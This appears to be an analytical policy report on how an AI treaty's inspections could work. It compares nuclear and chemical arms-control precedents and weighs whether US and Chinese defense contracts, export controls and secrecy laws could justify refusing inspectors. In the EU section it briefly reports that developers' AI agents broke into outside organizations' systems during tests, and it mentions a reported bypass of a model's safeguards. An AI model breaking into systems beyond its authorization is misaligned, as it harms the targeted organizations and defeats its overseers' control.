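Parchin is a large military complex near Tehran that makes and tests conventional explosives. IAEA inspectors visited parts of it twice in 2005 and found nothing unusual. The agency later received intelligence that Iran had installed a steel chamber in a Parchin building the inspectors had not visited, for explosive tests related to nuclear weapons. In early 2012, the agency asked to see the building.

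Iran refused access to Parchin, arguing that it was a military site with no nuclear activities. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so the International Atomic Energy Agency had no simple way to demand access. Over the following months, satellite images showed workers demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt.

The agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, entered the building in September 2015, more than three and a half years after the agency requested access. He found it empty and recently renovated. Iranian staff took the samples while the agency monitored them under an agreed procedure. Critics objected to letting the country under investigation collect the evidence, but the agency said it was satisfied that the samples were authentic.

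Laboratories found two particles of processed uranium, too few to prove a connection with nuclear weapons. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's statement that the building had been used to store chemicals. It also said that the construction work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers limited how long Iran could delay inspections of a suspicious site. If Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency could not agree on access within 14 days, a commission of the parties had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran had one of the commission's eight votes, and five were enough for a decision. No dispute is known to have gone through the full 24 days before the United States left the deal in 2018.

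### What separated workable limits from obstruction

| Case | Who decided on access | Deadline | Duty to offer other proof | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Treaty guarantees entry; both sides negotiate the details | 108 hours after arrival | Yes | Never requested as of July 2025 |
| US chemical weapons law | President | None | No | No known refusal |
| US nuclear exclusion | The department with the secret | None | No | Inspectors stay out of excluded sites |
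| Magna | Treaty | Permanent presence | Not needed | Monitoring right lasted 13 years |
| Iraq's presidential sites | Iraq, until the 1998 agreement | None that Iraq respected | Not respected | Inspectors found emptied buildings |
| Parchin | Iran, until the 2015 agreement | None | No | Two uranium particles in a renovated building |

Every case in the table involved military secrecy, so secrecy cannot explain the different results. Where inspection worked, the two sides had agreed on the limits of access before a dispute began. In Iraq and at Parchin, the host government set the limits while inspectors were asking to enter, when it already knew what they wanted to see.

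An AI agreement could copy the chemical convention's rule on who decides whether an inspection goes ahead, without any new technology. Under that rule, an inspection is automatic unless 31 states vote to stop it. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues also uses challenge inspections, to find undeclared chips. If the American and Chinese vetoes in that draft extended to these inspections, either country could block inspections of its own sites as easily as a president can under the 1998 law. The researchers put the two countries in charge because they expect no agreement to work without both, so getting an agreement may require accepting this weakness.

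An AI treaty could easily copy the deadlines in earlier treaties, but they would achieve less. Chemicals and uranium leave traces, so the IAEA still found particles at Parchin after years of construction. A training run leaves heat, which disperses, and files, which staff can delete in minutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable can give the host of an undeclared site 120 hours between notice and access. In that time, the 5,000 closed chips in the earlier example could perform about 8.6 × 10²³ operations, close to the draft treaty's limit for an entire new model.

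The chemical convention has a faster track for declared industrial plants, where access can begin about 39 hours after the minimum notice, but that is still ample time to delete files. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, draft treaty text on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cuts the convention's ten days for answering questions to five and says that even five may be too long. A shorter deadline cannot solve the problem alone, because inspectors would need a permanent presence, as at Magna, or records that the host could not alter.

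The duty to offer other proof would still apply legally at an AI facility, but the host would have trouble fulfilling it. At a chemical site, an inspector at the door may see that a room has no reactor vessels or ventilation for toxic gas, but a hall of chips looks much the same whether they are training a model or running one. Several standard measures, such as covering computers and logging them off, would also hide evidence, because the computers are what the inspectors came to check.

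The rule on samples is a better model because it limits what inspectors learn about a secret object to whether a banned substance is present. The United States, Russia and the IAEA tried something similar for nuclear weapons material between 1996 and 2002. They built prototype instruments that measured secret plutonium parts behind a barrier and displayed only whether each part met agreed criteria. The instruments worked in demonstrations, but the governments never put them into use. AI inspectors would need an equivalent device for computation, and as the previous section described, none exists that rivals could trust.

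Governments can rehearse inspections before such a device or a treaty exists. Wasil and colleagues recommend exercises in which one team tries to evade an inspection system so that others can fix its weaknesses. A government could run one at a data center with a classified room, much as Britain did at its own secret sites, to learn which measures the room's owners would tolerate.

Chips are good objects to count. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could watch a gate for chips much as the Soviet inspectors watched for missile stages. They could also compare the number of chips a country had bought with the number it could account for, as the inspectors in Iraq did with bacterial nutrients.

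Exit checks under the Chemical Weapons Convention would not catch someone removing a model's weights, because the convention exempts people and private cars leaving a site from inspection. That exemption makes sense when inspectors are looking for a tank of nerve agent, but not when the evidence is on a storage device that fits in a pocket.

For decades, the IAEA has assumed that a state needs about eight kilograms of plutonium for a first bomb. A limit on chips, by contrast, would need constant revision even if inspectors could count them perfectly, because training methods keep improving. At the rate of improvement given in the previous section, negotiators who allowed a closed section of 1,000 chips would have to reduce it to about 37 after three years to keep the same limit on what it could produce.

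## The grounds on which the United States or China could refuse

No treaty yet gives inspectors a right to enter an AI data center, so a refusal today would rest on national law or on the terms of the few AI rules that already entitle outsiders to information. The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of these rules. It applies to any developer that offers models in Europe, including American and Chinese companies, but it has an exemption for defense.

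### Defense exemptions in AI rules

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption can cover private companies as well as ministries. But it holds only "in so far" as the purpose is exclusive, so the law still applies to the ChatGPT that OpenAI sells in Europe, even though the copy on a classified American network is exempt.

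*Recital 24* of the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which helps explain the act's articles but is not binding by itself, covers systems with both military and civilian uses. The act applies to systems marketed for both purposes, and to any civilian use of a military system, even a temporary one. Armed forces can still use a civilian product for defense without bringing their own work under the act. Frontier developers sell to both military and civilian customers, so a Pentagon contract gives them no general exemption from European rules.

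Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", meaning finished products such as a chatbot, but a frontier developer's most important duties concern the general-purpose model inside the product. A developer might argue that a model trained only for the Pentagon is exempt along with the system that contains it. That argument would be much harder to make for a commercial model that was adapted into a military version.

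Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, and that a future court ruling could narrow the exemption. Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University told Tech Policy Press, in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that civilian and military AI are becoming harder to tell apart and that the act does not explicitly address dual-use systems, which serve both purposes. The recital addresses some of these systems, but it isn't binding, so a developer could contest it.

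The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has a broader exemption in its AI convention, which the United States signed in September 2024. China is not a party. Under Article 3, a government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that they respect international law. The article does not require that the activities serve only that purpose. The convention also does not cover national defense. But the United States would rarely need to use this exemption against inspectors, because the convention relies on governments' own reports and domestic oversight bodies.

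### What developers have told the European Commission

Until August 2026, European regulators depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in May, but that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to Mythos. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

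The Commission's AI Office received its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The office asked developers of the most advanced models how they secure the models, arrange outside evaluations and monitor use. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

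If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, through remote access or by examining the source code. These powers do not let it enter a data center, so the requests are only a limited test of how developers would respond to inspectors.

There are no public reports of a developer citing defense work in response to EU requests for information, but this is weak evidence because the replies are confidential. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said companies had already handed over information, but he declined to give details, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans* (The New Indian Express). *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about their agents' attacks on outside organizations, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent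 formal requests.

The public dispute is about a different exemption. The AI Act does not generally cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that developers' duties run from the start of a large training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, told Soares that applying the office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions, because the law regulates products. Four members of the European Parliament say the current rules do not cover testing.

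If they are right, a developer that wanted to keep European regulators away from an unreleased model would have a better argument in the research exemption than in its Pentagon contract. The exemption covers the period in which the model is being trained, whether or not the developer has military customers.

### What an auditor could learn about classified projects

Domestic auditors face fewer legal obstacles than foreign regulators, but they would still have to deal with classified projects. The White House accord promises external auditors, but there are no known published terms for how they will handle such projects. Existing secrecy rules suggest how they would.

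An auditor without a clearance could examine the commercial model, its safety tests and the ordinary data halls, but not a copy trained on secret data or the logs of how the military used it. Even with a clearance, she could see these only if the agency that owned the information agreed that she needed it for her work. Parts of her report might then be secret, and the board committee reviewing compliance might include directors without clearances, whom a company can formally exclude from classified matters. Those directors could not read the secret parts, even if the company truthfully announced that its auditor had seen everything.

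Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American military AI, argues that researchers, journalists and even some members of Congress struggle to get technical details about classified networks, and that nondisclosure clauses may prevent companies from explaining whether they have adjusted a model's safety filters. It suggests standards specifying which uses of AI on these networks need an independent audit and which contractors must cooperate with investigations.

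Such audits would not satisfy Beijing, but an auditor could help outsiders by certifying how many chips a developer has reserved for classified work, if the government let her publish the number.

### Grounds that need no defense contract

The United States has already used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreigner access to Mythos or Fable, a version of Mythos that Anthropic had restricted from cybersecurity tasks. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, the order applied "to any destination worldwide" and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models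 for everyone.

Lutnick gave no reason, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Hoefer (2026) cautioned at the time, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, that almost everything publicly known about the order was secondhand and that much of it came from people with an interest in the outcome.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 without a license. According to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026), some American companies, including Cisco, had kept access to an earlier preview throughout, while the order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) suggests instead that ENISA was still negotiating access when the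 order complicated the talks. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI institute did not get 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original.

The legal basis for the order is uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests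 it may lack that authority now. A customer with employees in Canada has sued. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers it unresolved what an AI company exports when foreigners use a model that stays in the United States.

Export rules apply more clearly to site visits. Under American regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner counts as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. A visual inspection can count if it reveals the technology. An inspector who counted chips or read a power meter would probably learn nothing controlled, but one who read training code might. The rules would therefore mainly obstruct checks in which inspectors examine or repeat a developer's computation. The government could remove this obstacle by granting a license or writing an exception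 into the agreement, so it could not credibly claim that its own export rules forced it to refuse.

Developers could also object that inspectors might steal their model weights. In September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Protection against a capable foreign state requires the two highest levels, and an inspector sent by such a state would already be inside the building. Security has probably improved since 2024, but no developer could dismiss the risk.

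The risk depends on what inspectors do there. The same paper describes a check in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with unreported training would fail to answer in time, and the auditor would learn only that it was in use. The method protects the weights completely, but it cannot distinguish training from inference, so it would be most useful for chips that are supposed to be idle.

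Trade secrets give an American company more of a claim to compensation than a right to refuse inspection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government might owe Monsanto money for disclosing pesticide data submitted under a promise of confidentiality. It owed nothing for data Monsanto submitted after the law warned that disclosure was possible. Congress could make inspection a condition of running a large AI data center, and companies that built one afterwards would have little basis for a lawsuit.

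### China's overlap of civilian and military AI

China's armed forces can use some of the country's leading models without a contract with the developers, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from that year in which military units mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. An unnamed American official had told Reuters in June that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The tenders do not prove this, since another contractor could download and install the model. Nor do they show whether any military work takes place at the sites where DeepSeek trains its models.

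The Chinese government encourages civilian companies to work with the military, a policy known as military-civil fusion that Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for regular coordination among universities, companies, research institutes and arms manufacturers, and for AI technology to move in both directions between civilian and military use. American officials often infer that any Chinese AI company may be serving the military. Chinese officials reply that such cooperation is common around the world, including in the United States. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies make that reply more convincing.

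But military-civil fusion is a policy and does not give any particular building a security status. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, would give Beijing a more specific ground for refusal. It covers secrets in science, technology and economic development as well as defense, and the secrecy administration decides disputed cases. American classification can also cover scientific and economic matters, but generally not what a company produces for itself. China could probably classify details of a civilian training campus more easily than the United States could, even without a military contract.

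| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What the government can make secret | Information it owns or controls, or that others produce for it | Broad categories that include science, technology and the economy |
| Technology exports | License needed to show controlled technology to a foreigner | License needed to export technologies on a government list |
| Other legal obstacles | A search warrant may be necessary if the owner objects | Companies need approval to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement |
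| Risk to staff who talk | Prosecution for revealing classified information | Prosecution under secrecy and counter-espionage laws |

China's counter-espionage law would make interviews especially difficult. Since 2023 it has covered any documents or data related to national security and interests, so an engineer could not be sure which questions were safe to answer. In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely because they might know trade or state secrets. China has admitted foreign chemical weapons inspectors since the 1990s and could authorize AI company staff to speak to inspectors, but an engineer would want that authorization in writing.

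The Pentagon can put a company on its list of Chinese military companies for contributing to military-civil fusion, even if the company has no known weapons contract. It added Tencent, which develops AI models and runs a large cloud business, in January 2025. The same month, the Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, another model developer, for allegedly helping to modernize China's military. Both companies rejected the accusations.

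These lists restrict purchases and exports and do not directly affect inspection, but both governments could cite them in a dispute. The United States might argue that Tencent's alleged military ties make its data centers especially important to inspect. China could answer that Tencent must have military secrets to protect if the Pentagon calls it a military company.

### How reciprocity would work

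Any exemption that the United States demanded for its own sites would have to be available to China as well, and the same wording could exempt more in China. If an agreement exempted companies that supply the armed forces, the United States could exempt the eight companies in the May agreements, while China could claim that military-civil fusion covers nearly its whole industry. If it exempted only rooms that contain state secrets, China could still close more rooms to inspectors because its secrecy law is broader.

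The two countries could avoid comparing their legal categories by agreeing on how much computing power each may close to inspectors for any reason. Suppose the United States had 10 million AI chips and China had 2 million. An exemption for 1 percent would let the United States close 100,000 chips and China 20,000. A limit of 5,000 chips each would look more equal, but if Chinese chips were a third as fast, China would need 15,000 to match the computing power of 5,000 American ones. A limit on total operations per second would be fairer, because a forbidden model takes the same amount of computation in either country.

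The agreement would also need a response to refusals. The two governments could schedule visits in pairs, so that if one turned inspectors away, the other could cancel the matching visit. Scher and colleagues propose supporting the two countries' own efforts to verify compliance, which suits paired visits because neither country would have to trust the other's inspectors. But retaliation deters refusal only if each government values seeing the other's sites more than it dislikes opening its own. If both preferred to have no inspectors, cancellations would continue until no visits remained.

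### Whether the contracts already justify a refusal

A government could make a serious case that existing defense contracts justify keeping AI inspectors out, though none is known to have done so. The military's copy of a model usually shares most or all of its weights with the commercial one. An inspector who obtained the commercial weights, or learned exactly how the developer had trained them, could look for inputs that make the model fail and try them on the military copy. The Pentagon would therefore have a security interest in the training campus even if no secret document had ever been there.

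The military value of commercial AI models is well documented. Fudan University cites the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, who said that US forces had used Maven, which relied heavily on Claude, in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days. The university also describes commercial models, cloud computing and military data as parts of an enduring system for producing military AI. China would struggle to claim that the United States made up this connection, because one of China's own leading universities has described it.

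The argument that inspection could help an adversary attack a military model is strong against checks that expose weights, code or training data, but it does not apply to all inspection. Knowing the number of chips in a hall or the capacity of its cables would not help anyone attack a model. The Pentagon has also agreed to use Nvidia's open models, whose weights anyone in China can download, so it evidently accepts public weights in some military systems. Anyone with a subscription can already test most commercial models for weaknesses. The argument is more convincing for unreleased models and for versions altered for military use.

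A government might not need a convincing argument to defend a refusal in its own courts. The D.C. Circuit was reluctant to interfere with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, and American judges would probably give similar weight to a claim that an inspection endangered military systems. The other party to an agreement has no reason to defer to such a claim and could treat a refusal to let inspectors count chips as a violation.

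### Whether refusal could be limited to classified work

A government could answer the previous argument by barring inspectors only from the places where classified work happens. The European exemption shows that lawmakers can exclude military work without excluding the whole company. American security rules apply to particular rooms and computers, and most known classified deployments run at sites other than the training campuses. On this view, a developer could give inspectors a short list of closed rooms and open everything else.

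This argument is persuasive for the publicly known deployments, but less so for the Pentagon's recent agreements, because neither the Pentagon nor the developers have said where all of that work takes place. The separation is also incomplete because the weights are shared. An inspector in a commercial hall could learn about a model that the military also uses, even if no secret documents are kept there.

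If the Pentagon carried out its plan to train models on secret data, a refusal to open just a few rooms to inspectors would be harder to accept, because those rooms could contain the work that mattered most to the agreement.

A government that wanted to limit its refusal could make its claim testable by declaring, before any dispute, which rooms were closed to inspectors and the maximum number of chips each could hold. Officials who refused to disclose even this would struggle to explain why the classified work required that secrecy, especially if they had insisted that the work was separate from commercial training.

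### Whether governments would refuse anyway

The June export order is the best evidence that defense contracts make little difference. The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from defense work more than three months earlier and was removing Claude from its systems. The US government still treated Anthropic's newest models as too important to share with foreigners, including allies, and gave no public explanation. An EU official told AFP that Europe could face another such delay. China's secrecy laws likewise let its government protect a civilian AI company with no known military contract.

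Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up the American technological lead and risk leaking sensitive information. A government unwilling to accept those consequences would reject inspections even if every developer had stayed out of defense work. A government that accepted them would already have decided that limiting dangerous AI was worth exposing some of its most valuable technology. Either way, its decision would depend mostly on how it judged the danger and the strategic stakes, and only slightly on a few hundred million dollars of defense contracts.

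The order supports only part of this argument, because it restricted the use of a model with unusual hacking abilities, not visits to a building, and Lutnick relaxed it after two weeks. The order's legal basis is also new and open to challenge, whereas the government's authority to protect classified information is well established. A president who had already decided to refuse an inspection would so have a safer legal argument at a site with classified work.

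The contracts also give the Pentagon a direct interest in the developers' facilities, so it could oppose an inspection that diplomats were willing to accept. After signing an agreement, a government could no longer refuse an inspection simply because frontier AI was strategically important, since that importance would be the reason for the agreement. It would need an exception that the other side had accepted, and negotiators have accepted military secrecy more often than any other.

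An inspection agreement would test fairly directly whether classified contracts lead the United States to refuse inspections, because some American developers have such contracts and Anthropic has lost its own. If the United States opened Anthropic's training campuses to inspectors but closed OpenAI's, the defense work would probably be the reason. If it closed both, the contracts would explain much less of the refusal.
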